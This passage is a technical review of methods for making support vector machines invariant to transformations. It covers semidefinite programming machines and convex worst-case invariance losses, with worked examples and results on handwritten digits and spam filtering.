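The conclusion fails without the blending. If only whole-pixel shifts are allowed, the sum of the products of neighbouring pixels is invariant, and it is 1 for (1, 1, 0, 0) and 0 for (1, 0, 1, 0), although both columns contain the same amount of ink. Useful invariant kernels also exist for other transformations. For example, (x·z)² is unchanged when either input changes sign, and *Learning with Algebraic Invariances* (2014) gives a method for modifying any kernel to be invariant to symmetries of this sort without making it slower to compute. *Learning with Transformation Invariant Kernels* (Walder and Chapelle, 2007) gives another impossibility result, that no non-trivial positive definite kernel can both depend only on the distance between its inputs and be invariant to changes of scale.

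For shifted images, Burges proposes a weaker requirement, that the kernel stay constant only to first order as the shift begins. Such a kernel can be built by converting each image into a slightly shorter list of numbers and applying any standard kernel to the list. Each independent symmetry removes one number, so with one symmetry an image of 256 pixels becomes a list of 255. With the conversion he derives, any change in the list for shifts of up to a pixel depends only on the size of the shift and is the same for every image. The SVM therefore has far less to learn about shifted digits than it would from the raw pixels.

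## Semidefinite programming machines demand correctness for every value of a parameter

Virtual examples constrain an SVM only at the angles that the designer picks, and a slope penalty only discourages changes near the original image. Graepel and Herbrich (2003), in *Invariant Pattern Recognition by Semidefinite Programming Machines*, replace each training image with the whole curve that it traces as the angle varies. The classifier must be correct at every point of that curve by the usual SVM margin:

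y·(w·x(θ)) ≥ 1 for every value of θ

Here x(θ) is the image transformed by θ, y is its label and w is the weight vector. Each value of θ gives one ordinary SVM constraint, so a single image contributes infinitely many. In the running example, a weight vector that classifies (2, 0) correctly can point anywhere within a range of 180 degrees. If it must also correctly classify every rotation of that point by up to 30 degrees, the range shrinks to 120 degrees.

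A finite set of transformed copies can miss margin violations that occur between them. In *Invariant pattern recognition*, a patent on the method, Graepel and Herbrich (2007) describe a curve that bulges into the margin between two neighbouring copies, even though both copies lie outside the margin.

Suppose, for example, that the input 2 has label +1 and a transformation changes it to 2 − θ + θ². The input −2 has label −1 and changes to −(2 − θ + θ²). The classifier multiplies the input by a single weight w. At θ = 0 and θ = 1, the transformed copies equal the original inputs, so training an SVM on them gives w = 0.5, and the positive copies score exactly 1. At θ = ½, the positive input becomes 1.75 and scores only 0.875, which is inside the margin.

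### From a curve to a polynomial

The curve of a rotating image in pixel space is too complicated to handle exactly, so Graepel and Herbrich replace it with a Taylor polynomial in the angle:

x(θ) ≈ X₀ + θ·X₁ + θ²·X₂

X₀ is the original image, X₁ is its tangent vector and X₂ is half its second derivative, which describes how the curve bends. As with tangent propagation, the program first smooths the image so that the derivatives exist.

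Because the classifier is linear, the score along the approximate curve is also a polynomial in θ. Subtracting the required margin gives

p(θ) = p₀ + p₁θ + p₂θ²

where p₀ = y·(w·X₀) − 1, p₁ = y·(w·X₁) and p₂ = y·(w·X₂). The infinitely many constraints on one image now amount to a single condition, that p(θ) is never negative.

Without the quadratic term, the approximate curve would be a straight line, and a score that changes along an endless line eventually falls below any limit. The condition would therefore force the slope p₁ to be exactly zero, as tangent propagation would with an infinitely strong penalty. Graepel and Herbrich also argue in their patent that linear approximations are substantially inaccurate for most transformations.

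### The matrix condition

To check a polynomial at every θ at once, the method uses a matrix. A symmetric matrix P is positive semidefinite if zᵀPz is at least zero for every vector z. De Bie (2007), in *Deploying SDP for machine learning*, uses the equivalent definition that none of the matrix's eigenvalues is negative. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c),

zᵀPz = a·z₁² + 2b·z₁z₂ + c·z₂²

and this is never negative exactly when a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and ac ≥ b².

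Setting z = (1, θ) turns the expression into a + 2bθ + cθ², an ordinary quadratic in θ. The quadratic p(θ) is therefore never negative exactly when the matrix with these rows is positive semidefinite:

(p₀, ½p₁)
(½p₁, p₂)

In the one-number example, p₀ = 2w − 1, p₁ = −w and p₂ = w. The condition ac ≥ b² becomes (2w − 1)·w ≥ w²/4, which requires w to be at least 4/7, about 0.571. At w = 4/7, p(θ) = (4/7)·(θ − ½)². The score is exactly 1 at θ = ½ and higher everywhere else, so one small matrix constraint removes the shortfall that the two copies left.

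A more accurate Taylor polynomial has a higher degree and needs a larger matrix. A theorem by Yurii Nesterov states that a polynomial of degree 2l in one variable θ is never negative exactly when it equals zᵀPz for some positive semidefinite matrix P, where z = (1, θ, θ², …, θˡ). If P is positive semidefinite, zᵀPz is never negative by definition. For the converse, Graepel and Herbrich use the fact that any never-negative polynomial in one variable is a sum of squares of other polynomials. If a vector q holds the coefficients of one of those polynomials, its square is zᵀ(q qᵀ)z. P is the sum of these matrices q qᵀ, and it is positive semidefinite because each of them is.

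When the polynomial has degree four or higher, it no longer determines the matrix completely. A polynomial of degree four has five coefficients, but a symmetric 3×3 matrix has six independent entries, so the solver must choose one additional number for each training image.

Training is now a semidefinite program, which minimises a linear function of some unknowns while keeping a matrix positive semidefinite. The entries of the matrix depend linearly on the unknowns. The SVM's squared weight length isn't linear, so the solver minimises a new variable t under the condition t ≥ ‖w‖², which can also be written as a matrix condition. In De Bie's smallest example, the matrix with rows (1, u) and (u, t) is positive semidefinite exactly when t ≥ u². Each training image adds its own small block to the matrix.

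The infinitely many constraints remain, but the solver handles them implicitly. Graepel, Herbrich and colleagues prove in *Semidefinite Programming by Perceptron Learning* that every semidefinite program is a linear program with infinitely many constraints, because each choice of z gives one constraint, zᵀPz ≥ 0, that is linear in the unknowns. The problem therefore stays convex. For the two-row matrix, choosing z = (1, θ) gives back the original SVM constraint at θ.

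### Limiting the curve to a segment

The running example has no solution if θ can take any value. The quadratic approximation moves (2, 0) to (2 − θ², 2θ), so the matrix has the rows

(2w₁ − 1, w₂)
(w₂, −w₁)

The top left entry requires w₁ to be at least 0.5, and the bottom right entry requires it to be zero or less, so no solution exists. An exact rotation has no solution either, since half a turn swaps the two points. But the approximation adds another difficulty, because it moves the point along a parabola, which never returns to its start as a circle does. At half a turn, it puts the point at (−7.87, 6.28), far outside the circle that the exact rotation follows.

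Graepel and Herbrich therefore restrict θ to a segment from −τ to τ, and they use this version in their experiments. Their method substitutes

θ = τ·(x² − 1)/(x² + 1)

When x is 0, θ is −τ. When x is 1, θ is 0, and as x grows without limit, θ approaches τ. An unrestricted x therefore covers the permitted angles and no others. Multiplying p(θ) by (x² + 1)² clears the fractions and gives a polynomial in x:

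p(−τ) + 2(p₀ − p₂τ²)·x² + p(τ)·x⁴

Nesterov's theorem applies to this polynomial as before. Its first and last coefficients are how far the score exceeds the required margin at the two ends of the segment, and the middle coefficient accounts for any dip between those ends. The restriction doubles the degree of the polynomial, so a quadratic curve needs a matrix with three rows.

For a limit of 30 degrees, τ is 0.524 radians, and the shortest weight vector that meets the condition is (0.579, 0). The polynomial in x is then 0.635x², which is zero at x = 0 and positive elsewhere. The exact rotation requires a first weight of 0.577, so the approximation makes the requirement slightly too strict, and the difference grows quickly as the limit increases.

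| Largest rotation either way | First weight, quadratic approximation | First weight, exact rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.579 | 0.577 |
| 60° | 1.107 | 1.000 |
| 75° | 3.490 | 1.932 |
| 85° | no solution | 5.737 |
| 90° | no solution | no solution |

Unlike tangent propagation, the method puts the rotation limit directly into the training problem. But the guarantee covers the approximate curve, and at 85 degrees the approximation rules out a classifier that would have handled every real rotation. For other transformations, the error could instead make the requirement too weak.

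### Support vectors at angles never supplied

An ordinary SVM gives each training example one multiplier, which is zero unless the example is a support vector. For a quadratic curve without a segment restriction, the semidefinite program gives each example three numbers, α, β and γ, arranged in a matrix with rows (α, β) and (β, γ). They are all zero unless the curve touches the edge of the margin, in which case β/α is the value of θ at the point of contact.

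In the one-number example, each input has α = 0.163 and β = 0.082, so the contact is at θ = ½, where the transformed inputs are 1.75 and −1.75. Multiplying each by its label and by 0.163, then adding the results, gives the weight, 0.571. Graepel and Herbrich call such points truly virtual support vectors because nobody supplied them to the program, whereas ordinary virtual support vectors are copies at settings the designer chose in advance.

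The running example gains little from this, because copies at −30 and +30 degrees are already enough. A digit image moves through a space with many more dimensions, and its curve can bend towards the boundary in the middle of the segment.

Graepel and Herbrich illustrate this with ten USPS images of 1s and 9s. They reduced each image to two numbers, the average brightness of its top half and of its bottom half, and allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees. The line separating the two digits is determined by points on the curves traced by these rotations that were not in the training set.

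### The test on USPS digits

The main experiment used all 256 pixels and compared three classifiers on each of the 45 pairs of digits. For every pair, Graepel and Herbrich drew 50 training sets of 20 images and measured the error on independent test sets of 250. They rotated the digits of one class by −10 degrees and those of the other by +10 degrees. The virtual support vector machine was trained on the support vectors of an ordinary SVM and on copies of them rotated by 10 degrees in each direction. These copies came from the same quadratic approximation that the semidefinite programming machine used, so both methods had the same information about rotation.

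The semidefinite programming machine did clearly better than the ordinary SVM but only slightly better than virtual support vectors. Graepel and Herbrich show the average errors for the 45 pairs in scatter plots, without an overall average or a significance test, so the size of the machine's advantage over virtual support vectors is uncertain.

The opposite rotations also make the comparison with the ordinary SVM hard to interpret. The paper does not specify whether the test digits were rotated too. If they were not, tilt was a misleading clue in the training data, and any method that discounts tilt would have had an advantage.

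Graepel and Herbrich suggest that the small gain over virtual support vectors could come from how that method selects examples. It transforms only the support vectors of the first SVM, while the semidefinite program uses the curve of every image. This difference matters in the earlier variation on the running example, where virtual support vectors missed the point (3, 6). The semidefinite program gives the weights (0.704, 0.206), which classify all permitted rotations of all four points correctly. Training an SVM on rotated copies of all 20 images would have tested this explanation with little extra work, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

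If the selection does explain the difference, covering the angles between the copies contributed little. This would be expected with a single parameter, because between two copies a distance h apart, a quadratic score can fall below the lower of the two copies' scores by at most p₂h²/4. In the one-number example, where the copies are 1 apart and w is 0.5, this is 0.125. Halving the spacing cuts this maximum to a quarter, so a few copies approximate the full curve well.

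Kumar, Torr and Zisserman later tested the same idea in *An Invariant Large Margin Nearest Neighbour Classifier* and found it no more accurate than training on transformed copies. Their method learns a distance for comparing inputs with stored examples, and uses polynomial curves to make that distance tolerate transformations. They tested it on measurements of iris flowers, allowing small changes in the length and width of petals and sepals. Average accuracy was 97.4 percent with the curves and 92.1 percent without them. Training the version without curves on ten scaled copies of each flower also gave 97.4 percent, but took more computation.

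### Several parameters and kernels

Graepel and Herbrich expected a larger advantage with several transformations at once, but did not test this. They argued that in many dimensions, most of a shape's volume lies close to its surface, and the points that limit a linear classifier are on that surface. A grid of copies also grows exponentially with the number of transformations, while a quadratic approximation in six parameters needs a matrix with only seven rows.

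The theory is also weaker with several parameters. A positive semidefinite matrix still guarantees that a polynomial is never negative, but some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares and so have no such matrix. The solver may then reject a classifier that meets the real requirement. The matrix condition is exact for a quadratic with unrestricted parameters, but the running example shows that designers need limits on the parameters.

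*A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi, 2019) explains why no simple fix exists. Deciding whether a quadratic stays non-negative within a region with flat sides is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases. A computer can check a stricter sum-of-squares condition instead, but the matrix this requires grows quickly, with roughly n^d rows for a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables.

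Kumar and his colleagues trained with three parameters at once, covering rotations of up to 5 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. They tested whether the method could recognise the faces of 11 characters in an episode of a television series. In the harder of two tests, the training faces came from the first 30 percent of the episode and the test faces from the last 40 percent. The best version with invariance identified 32.0 percent of the test faces, compared with 24.3 percent for the same version without it and 30.0 percent for an SVM with no knowledge of the transformations.

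Kernels were another open question. With a kernel, the curve lies in the feature space, so its Taylor polynomial requires derivatives of the kernel. Graepel and Herbrich calculate that, for a quadratic curve, the work needed to compute each entry of the kernel matrix exactly grows with the fourth power of the number of input coordinates, which is about 4 billion for 256 pixels. They conclude that the method needs an efficient approximation. Chapelle and Schölkopf used finite differences for tangent vectors. The same technique could estimate the hardest of these derivatives from nine kernel values, with some loss of numerical precision, so the obstacle looks practical rather than fundamental.

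### The hope of training on 100,000 examples

The experiments used 20 images at a time, but Graepel and Herbrich expected modern solvers to handle between 100,000 and a million. They pointed out that the large matrix consists of many small, separate blocks. They also expected the number of unknowns to depend on the number of pixels, not on the number of images. This is true for quadratic curves without a limit on the angle, but the segment version needs one more unknown for every image, although each appears in only one block.

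Larger training sets would also need a change to the formulation, which requires every example to meet the margin. This causes no difficulty with 20 images. Each quadratic curve depends on three vectors, so 20 images give 60 vectors in a space of 256 dimensions. If these vectors are linearly independent, some weight vector gives every image a constant score of 1 or −1 along its entire curve. With more than 85 images, there are more vectors than dimensions, so this is no longer guaranteed. Kumar and his colleagues use a hinge loss in their version to allow examples to miss the margin.

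Another reason for optimism was that a solution might only need to satisfy the constraints, without having the widest margin. Graepel and Herbrich suggested finding one with a perceptron, a simple algorithm that corrects its weights whenever it finds a violated constraint. Graepel and colleagues tested such a solver on a standard problem of dividing a 100-node network. It took about 60 hours to come within 1 percent of the best solution, while a conventional solver took less than 12 seconds. The perceptron solver spent most of its time searching for violated constraints in one large matrix, so the result is weaker evidence about problems with many small matrices. Still, it did not support the idea that the perceptron would make large problems practical.

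Later work did not bear out the hope. In 2007, Teo and colleagues described semidefinite programs as typically hard to solve for large problems, and treated the method as a special case of a more general loss that they expected to minimise much faster. Kumar and colleagues had 24,244 faces that year but trained only on representative examples, about a tenth of the training set. Training took between 8 and 24 hours, partly because they used a general-purpose solver. Also in 2007, Loosli and colleagues handled eight million digits by selecting transformed copies, without semidefinite programming. Herbrich's project page, *Semidefinite Programming for Classification Learning*, lists only the two papers from 2003 for this line of work.

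Solvers have since improved a great deal. *cuHALLaR* (2025) solves semidefinite programs with matrices of more than 8 million rows on graphics processors, in one case in 142 seconds. Its speed depends on the solution having a simple, low-rank structure, as it does when filling in the missing entries of a large table. *CuClarabel* (Chen, Tse and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver closer to what Graepel and Herbrich needed. It processes many small matrix conditions in parallel, provided that they are all the same size and have at most 32 rows. The blocks for quadratic curves on a segment have three rows each. Their small size also helps because, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the largest block mainly determines how much computation a semidefinite program needs. Training on 100,000 images may therefore be feasible now, but neither solver paper reports training this classifier.

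## Convex learning with invariances minimises the loss of the worst transformation

The semidefinite method needs every transformation to follow a polynomial curve and the problem to be solved with a specialised solver. Teo and colleagues removed both requirements in 2007. Their method needs only a program that takes an example and the current classifier and returns the transformation on which the classifier does worst. The transformation set can be a curve, a list of 20 distortions, or a rule about how many words in an email may change.

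### The loss

The method works with any number of classes. The classifier gives each label y′ a score f(x, y′) and predicts the label with the highest score. If the correct label is y, the loss on one example is

ℓ(x, y, f) = maximum over s and y′ of [ Γ(y, y′)·(f(s(x), y′) − f(s(x), y)) + Δ(y, y′, s) ]

The variable s runs over the transformation set and y′ over all labels. The difference in the inner brackets is the margin violation, the amount by which label y′ outscores the correct label after the transformation. Δ is the penalty for predicting y′ when the answer is y, usually 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Γ is a non-negative weight that can make some confusions count more than others, and Teo and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments. Choosing y′ = y gives zero, so the loss is never negative.

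With two classes, f(x, y) can be half of y times the ordinary score w·x. The loss then becomes the largest hinge loss over the transformation set:

maximum over s of max(0, 1 − y·(w·s(x)))

Averaged over the training examples, this is the worst-case objective.

The cost can also depend on the transformation. Teo and colleagues suggest a small cost for mistakes on extremely over-exposed photographs, which are almost impossible to label. Suppose that in the running example the cost falls linearly from 1 without rotation to 0.5 at 30 degrees. The classifier must then score at least 1 on the original point, but only 0.5 on the two extreme copies. The plain SVM's weights, (0.5, 0), give those copies a score of 0.866 and already meet every requirement.

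This discount has a limited effect, because it doesn't apply to the margin violation. If a copy at 30 degrees had a score of −3, its loss would be 3.5 instead of 4. An extreme transformation that the classifier gets badly wrong can therefore still dominate training.

### Why the loss is convex and bounds the error

The loss is convex in the weights if the score is linear in them. For a fixed transformation and a fixed label, the expression in the outer brackets is then a linear function of the weights plus a constant, and the loss is the largest of these functions. At any mixture of two weight vectors, such as their midpoint, each function equals the same mixture of its values at the two vectors, so it can't exceed that mixture of the two losses. Since this is true of every function, it is also true of the largest one, which is the definition of convexity.

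In the running example, with the first weight fixed at 0.5, the loss on (2, 0) is 0.134 + w₂ at −30 degrees and 0.134 − w₂ at +30 degrees. The larger of the two is 0.134 + |w₂|, a V-shaped curve with its lowest point at w₂ = 0. The proof does not depend on the shape of the transformation set, which can be infinite, discrete or different for each label.

The loss is also an upper bound on the cost of the worst mistake. Let s* be the transformation that leads to the most costly prediction, and let y* be that prediction. Since the classifier predicts y*, y* scores at least as high as the correct label, so the margin violation is zero or positive. The expression in the outer brackets is then at least Δ(y, y*, s*), and so is the loss, which is the maximum of that expression.

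If every mistake counts as 1, a loss below 1 on a training example guarantees that the classifier labels every permitted version of that example correctly. The average loss is an upper limit on the share of training examples that the classifier mislabels under some permitted transformation. The guarantee does not extend to new examples.

Requiring a linear score rules out deep networks but not kernels, since an SVM's score is linear in its feature-space weights. Benefiting from the convexity also requires an exact search for the worst transformation, which can be hard even when the loss is convex. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) gives an example in which an opponent removes the same few words from every email. The loss is still convex in the weights, but finding the worst words to remove requires considering each word's effect on all the emails together. Globerson and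 Roweis found no efficient way to do this unless there were few enough combinations to try them all.

### Adding only the most violated transformation

An infinite transformation set gives infinitely many requirements, but only a few of them determine the solution. The training algorithm looks for those few:

1. Start with all weights at zero and an empty list of transformations for each example.
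2. For one example, find the transformation and label with the highest loss under the current weights.
3. If this loss exceeds the highest loss on the example's list by more than a tolerance ε, add the transformation and label to the list and retrain on all the lists.
4. Go on to the next example, and stop when a full pass adds nothing.

Every rotation in the running example has the same loss at zero weights, so starting from the tilted weights is more informative. The example assumes that violations are penalised heavily enough for retraining to remove them whenever possible. The table shows only the point (2, 0) because its mirror image (−2, 0) imposes the same requirements.

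| Rotations on the list | Weights | Worst rotation | Its score | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | (0.5, 0.5) | −30° | 0.366 | 0.634 |
| −30° | (0.433, −0.25) | +30° | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −30° and +30° | (0.577, 0) | −30° and +30° | 1.000 | 0 |

The algorithm picks the −30 degree rotation, overcorrects, picks the +30 degree rotation and stops, since these two copies cover every angle between them.

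The tolerance ε also limits the error in the final answer. The lists leave out some transformations, so the solver's problem never has a higher loss than the full problem. When the algorithm stops, the true loss on each example is at most ε above the loss on its list. The full objective at the final weights is therefore within ε of its minimum.

Teo and colleagues treat each pair of a transformation and a label as a single label, so they can reuse a convergence proof for structured SVMs, which predict complex outputs such as sequences. The proof shows that running time grows at most in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, and they add that a closer analysis improves this to 1/ε. At the improved rate, reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 10 times as long, rather than 100 times. Neither rate depends on the number of transformations, although a larger set can make each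 search through it slower.

These guarantees fail if the search misses the worst transformation. In the running example, a search that never tried positive angles would stop at weights (0.5, −0.134) and report a loss of zero, even though the loss at +30 degrees would be 0.268.

Teo and colleagues also give an online version for large datasets. At step t, it takes one example, finds its worst transformation, multiplies the weights by 1 − 1/t, and moves them towards classifying the transformed example correctly. After T steps, the average gap from the best objective has a guaranteed upper bound proportional to (1 + log T)/T. Increasing T from 1,000 to 10,000 makes this bound about eight times smaller.

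### Earlier methods as special cases

If the transformation set contains only the identity map, the loss is the ordinary hinge loss. Larger sets reproduce several earlier methods.

Teo and colleagues object that it is unclear which objective the three-step virtual support vector procedure minimises. The invariance loss has a stated objective, and the search for the worst transformation produces the transformed support vectors as it runs. The search also examines every example, so it finds the rotation of (3, 6) that the three-step procedure misses.

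**Polynomial curves.** In the one-number example used for the semidefinite method, the search finds the worst point of the curve at θ = ½. Retraining with this copy added to those at θ = 0 and θ = 1 gives a weight of 0.571, the same as the semidefinite program. For a quadratic curve on a segment, the search only has to check the two ends and the turning point. Teo and colleagues did not report a timing comparison with semidefinite solvers.

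**Uncertain measurements.** Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola handled missing data by surrounding each input with an ellipsoid of possible values. Training then required a second-order cone program, a convex problem that Teo and colleagues considered practical only for very small datasets. A formula gives the worst point in an ellipsoid. In a ball of radius r, that point lowers the score by r times the length of the weight vector. If (2, 0) could move by up to 0.5 in any direction, its score under weights (0.5, 0) could fall from 1 to 0.75.

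Globerson and Roweis wanted classifiers that do not depend on a few features that may later disappear, such as camera pixels that die or a word like "hurricane", which might identify spam for one season and then vanish from it. Their transformation set lets an opponent zero out up to K features of each input.

Suppose a spam email contains one word three times and another once. An SVM trained on this email alone has weights (0.3, 0.1), so the frequent word contributes 0.9 of the total score of 1. Deleting that word leaves a score of 0.1. If the email must still score at least 1 after either word is deleted, the weights become (0.333, 1), and each word is enough by itself. The margin shrinks because the weight vector is more than three times as long.

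Tangent propagation and training on random copies add up contributions from different directions or copies, while the invariance loss takes only the largest, so neither method is a special case of convex learning with invariances.

The general algorithm made the deletion method usable on much larger problems. Globerson and Roweis had turned training into a quadratic program with at least one variable for each combination of example and feature. They considered this feasible for a few thousand examples and features. A spam collection with 4,000 emails and 206,908 features would need more than 800 million variables.

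In a chapter of Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' book *Dataset Shift* (2008), the four researchers who proposed the invariance loss solve the deletion problem with a bundle method instead. At each step, the program finds the worst deletions for every email and uses them to calculate a flat surface that touches the total loss at the current weights and lies below it everywhere else. It then replaces the true loss with the highest of the surfaces found so far at each point, and minimises the resulting objective. The true objective can still improve by at most the gap between its current value and this minimum. In practice, the method needed at most a few hundred steps, and the time and memory for each step grew only linearly with the size of the data.

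### Twenty distortions of handwritten digits

Teo and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST with 20 transformations: one-pixel shifts in four directions, two-pixel shifts in eight, rotations of 10 degrees either way, two changes of size and four slants. They used 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 training images per digit and the standard test set. They compared the resulting classifier with an ordinary SVM and an SVM trained on the original images and all their transformed copies. All three used a Gaussian kernel.

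Both methods that used the transformations were much more accurate than the ordinary SVM. The invariance loss improved accuracy about as much as training on all the copies did, but with about half as many support vectors, so the finished classifier needs roughly half the computation. It still had more support vectors than the ordinary SVM.

The way the two objectives count mistakes may explain the smaller number of support vectors. With 50 images per digit, the SVM trained on copies has 10,500 separate examples, and each can become a support vector. The invariance loss has 500 examples, and a copy contributes to the loss only if it is among the worst for its original.

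The two objectives also weight untidy digits differently. Suppose the classifier gets one digit wrong in all 21 versions and another in only one, with a hinge loss of 2 for every wrong version. Training on copies gives the first digit 21 times as much weight as the second, whereas the worst-case loss weights them equally.

The test used a short list of transformations, so the search could try every one. The test therefore confirms that the loss works with a kernel, but not that the search would work for a continuous range of rotations and shifts. With a Gaussian kernel, an image's score can rise and fall several times as the image rotates, so a program that checks only selected angles may miss the lowest point. The comparison also left out the three-step virtual support vector procedure.

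### Searching through rescaled word counts

The spam test used a transformation set far too large to list. The filter represents an email by its word counts, ignoring word order. Teo and colleagues allowed up to K of these counts to change, each by a factor between l and u. Deletion is the special case with l = 0 and u = 1.

Consider a spam email, labeled +1, with four different words. At most two counts may change, by factors between 0.5 and 2.

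| Word | Count | Weight | Contribution to score | Most harmful change | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | halve | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | halve | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | double | 0.8 |
| D | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | double | 0.6 |

The original score is 1.1, a correct answer with no hinge loss. Words A and B suggest spam, while C and D suggest a legitimate email. Halving the count of A or B, or doubling the count of C or D, therefore lowers the score. The two most harmful changes are halving A and doubling C. Together they change the counts from (2, 1, 1, 3) to (1, 1, 2, 3), which lowers the score to −0.7 and raises the hinge loss to 1.7.

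The program finds these changes by sorting the words by their contributions, here −0.8, −0.6, 0.5 and 2.0. At each of K steps, it compares the harm from doubling the lowest word on the list with the harm from halving the highest, makes the more harmful change, and removes that word. In the example, it first compares 0.8 with 1.0 and halves A, then compares 0.8 with 0.25 and doubles C.

This gives the exact worst case because the score is a sum of separate contributions, so changing one word does not affect the harm from changing another. The most harmful factor for each word is always l or u. Sorting takes little time even for a long email, whereas checking every choice of ten words from an email with 200 different ones would mean checking about 2 × 10¹⁶ combinations.

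With a nonlinear kernel, the effect of changing one word depends on the other words, so sorting no longer works. The chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues' book describes globally optimal training for deletion with such kernels as an open challenge.

The set only partly describes what spammers do. It covers repeating a harmless word that is already in the email but not adding a new one, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. It also includes changes that make legitimate emails look like spam, which their senders have no reason to make. For those emails, the worst-case loss mainly discourages the filter from relying on a few words.

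### The spam results

The emails came from a 2006 competition on personalised spam filtering. Teo and colleagues trained on 4,000 emails and tested on three inboxes of 2,500 each. They chose the settings on a separate tuning collection. The table also shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random spam email scores higher than a random legitimate one.

| Loss | Accuracy | AUC | Mistakes on 7,500 emails | Chosen transformation set |
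|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge loss | 74.75% | 83.63% | 1,894 | none |
| Word deletion | 81.73% | 87.79% | 1,370 | up to 14 words |
| Word rescaling | 83.71% | 89.14% | 1,222 | up to 10 words, factors from 0.5 to 8 |

Both invariance losses beat the hinge loss, and the probability of such differences arising by chance was below 10⁻³² in a significance test. Teo and colleagues did not report a test of the smaller difference between deletion and rescaling. Their rescaling factors are a surprising model of spam, because a word could appear eight times as often but could not disappear, even though disappearing words were the original motivation.

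How a filter represents emails can matter as much as the choice between deletion and rescaling. For the later chapter, the same researchers recorded only whether each word was present and scaled every email's feature vector to the same length. The ordinary SVM's accuracy was then 77.20 percent, and word deletion raised it to 86.63 percent, higher than the earlier result for rescaling. The chapter does not report rescaling on these features.

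The gains were large partly because the test emails differed so much from the training emails. Bickel (2006) explains in the call for participation, *ECML-PKDD Discovery Challenge 2006*, that email providers cannot rely on users to label their own messages. They have to train filters on public sources such as newsgroup messages and spam traps, which are hidden addresses that only spammers' programs find. Bickel and Scheffer add in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering Based on Biased Samples* that such messages do not adequately represent most inboxes. The chapter on word deletion instead describes the training emails as coming from a single inbox, but in both accounts the filter had to work on other people's mail.

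Pfahringer, one of the competitors, measured the effect of this change in *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector* by training an ordinary SVM on the 4,000 labeled emails of the tuning collection. Its error was 0.95 percent on held-out emails from the same source and 20.56 percent on another mailbox. He suggests that the SVM may have relied on words that were useful in one mailbox but not in the other. The deletion and rescaling losses address this problem by spreading the weight over more words.

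The tuning collection had the same kind of mismatch, which helped Teo and colleagues choose useful settings. A designer with only the 4,000 training emails would have seen an error of about 1 percent and had little reason to allow 10 or 14 words to change. Pfahringer's own entry handled the mismatch differently, by learning from the unlabeled emails in each test inbox, which the invariance loss does not use.

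The organisers released the emails in March 2006, before Teo and colleagues published their method, and nobody altered the test messages afterwards, so no spammer had responded to the filter. The result is good evidence that the loss helps when word use differs between mailboxes, but it does not measure how the filter would perform once spammers had studied it.

### Tests with deleted features and later emails

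Globerson and Roweis tested the deletion method by training classifiers for 12 pairs of MNIST digits on 50 images per digit, then deleting up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. The ordinary SVM's error rose faster than the deletion method's. For 4s against 7s with 50 missing pixels, accuracy improved as K rose to 25. The best K was probably smaller than the number of missing pixels because deleting the 25 most important pixels can do more damage than deleting 50 random ones. The test favoured the method somewhat, because they chose K using other images with the same number of deletions.

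They also trained spam filters on only 50 emails, described by 57 features. The deletion method did better than the SVM even when no words were missing from the test emails. They suggest that either the emails changed over time or the SVM overfitted the small training set. If the SVM overfitted, the method can help simply by spreading the weight more evenly.

In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer tested the invariance loss on two email collections, one of 65,000 public messages and one of 40,000 private messages. They repeatedly trained filters on 200 of the oldest messages and tested them on later ones. The invariance loss gave a significantly higher AUC than an ordinary SVM on both collections.

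A larger test by Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer was less favourable to the invariance loss. It divided the later emails in each of four collections into 20 consecutive periods, giving 80 comparisons. The transformation set allowed deleting up to 25 words from each spam email and left legitimate emails unchanged. Against an ordinary SVM, the invariance loss did significantly better in 20 comparisons and significantly worse in 30. Against logistic regression, another standard linear method, it did better in 29 and worse in 19. Against each of two models that gave the spammer its own objective, it did worse in 57 comparisons, and it did better in 5 against one and 3 against the other.

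The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different measures of success. AUC depends only on how a filter ranks emails, while the measure used by Brückner and colleagues also depends on the filter's threshold for classifying an email as spam. Together, the studies suggest that word deletion describes change over time less well than the 2006 competition result implied. Spam also gains new words, which deletions cannot represent.

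### Later work on convex invariance

*Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, a 2008 paper by Dekel and Shamir, returns to the problem of features that go missing after training. It approximates the exact problem with a linear program and analyses how close the approximation is. It also proves limits on the classifier's error on new data, which the bound of Teo and colleagues does not provide. A second version of the method uses a modified perceptron to learn from one example at a time.

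Ma, Ganapathiraman and colleagues (2020), in *Convex Representation Learning for Generalized Invariance in Semi-Inner-Product Space*, also used the idea of a convex maximum, but to learn a representation, a new list of numbers for each input that already reflects the invariance and that other classifiers can use. Methods that penalise violations can handle many kinds of invariance, but Ma and colleagues point out that most of them make the training problem non-convex. They value convexity partly because it makes failures easier to interpret. If training always finds the global minimum, poor results must come from the model and not from a poor local minimum.

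Their method measures violations with a semi-norm, a convex function R(f) that doubles when f doubles and can be zero even if f is not. They prove that, under mild conditions, every such function is the maximum of a collection of linear functions, and the invariance loss has the same structure. Training adds R(f)² to the usual penalty on the size of f. An earlier method by Ma and others used a sum of squared violations, which gives a simple formula for a new kernel. The semi-norm can instead count only the largest violation, which Ma and colleagues consider more sensible when there are very many invariances.

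One semi-norm for the running example is the largest change in the score of (2, 0) over the permitted rotations. For weights (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.634. For the weights that the invariance loss selects, (0.577, 0), it is 0.155, because the score still falls from 1.155 to 1 at the ends of the range. The invariance loss is zero for these weights, since every rotation is correct by the required margin. A semi-norm still penalises changes in the score and does not need labels, so it suits a representation that designers may later use for other tasks.

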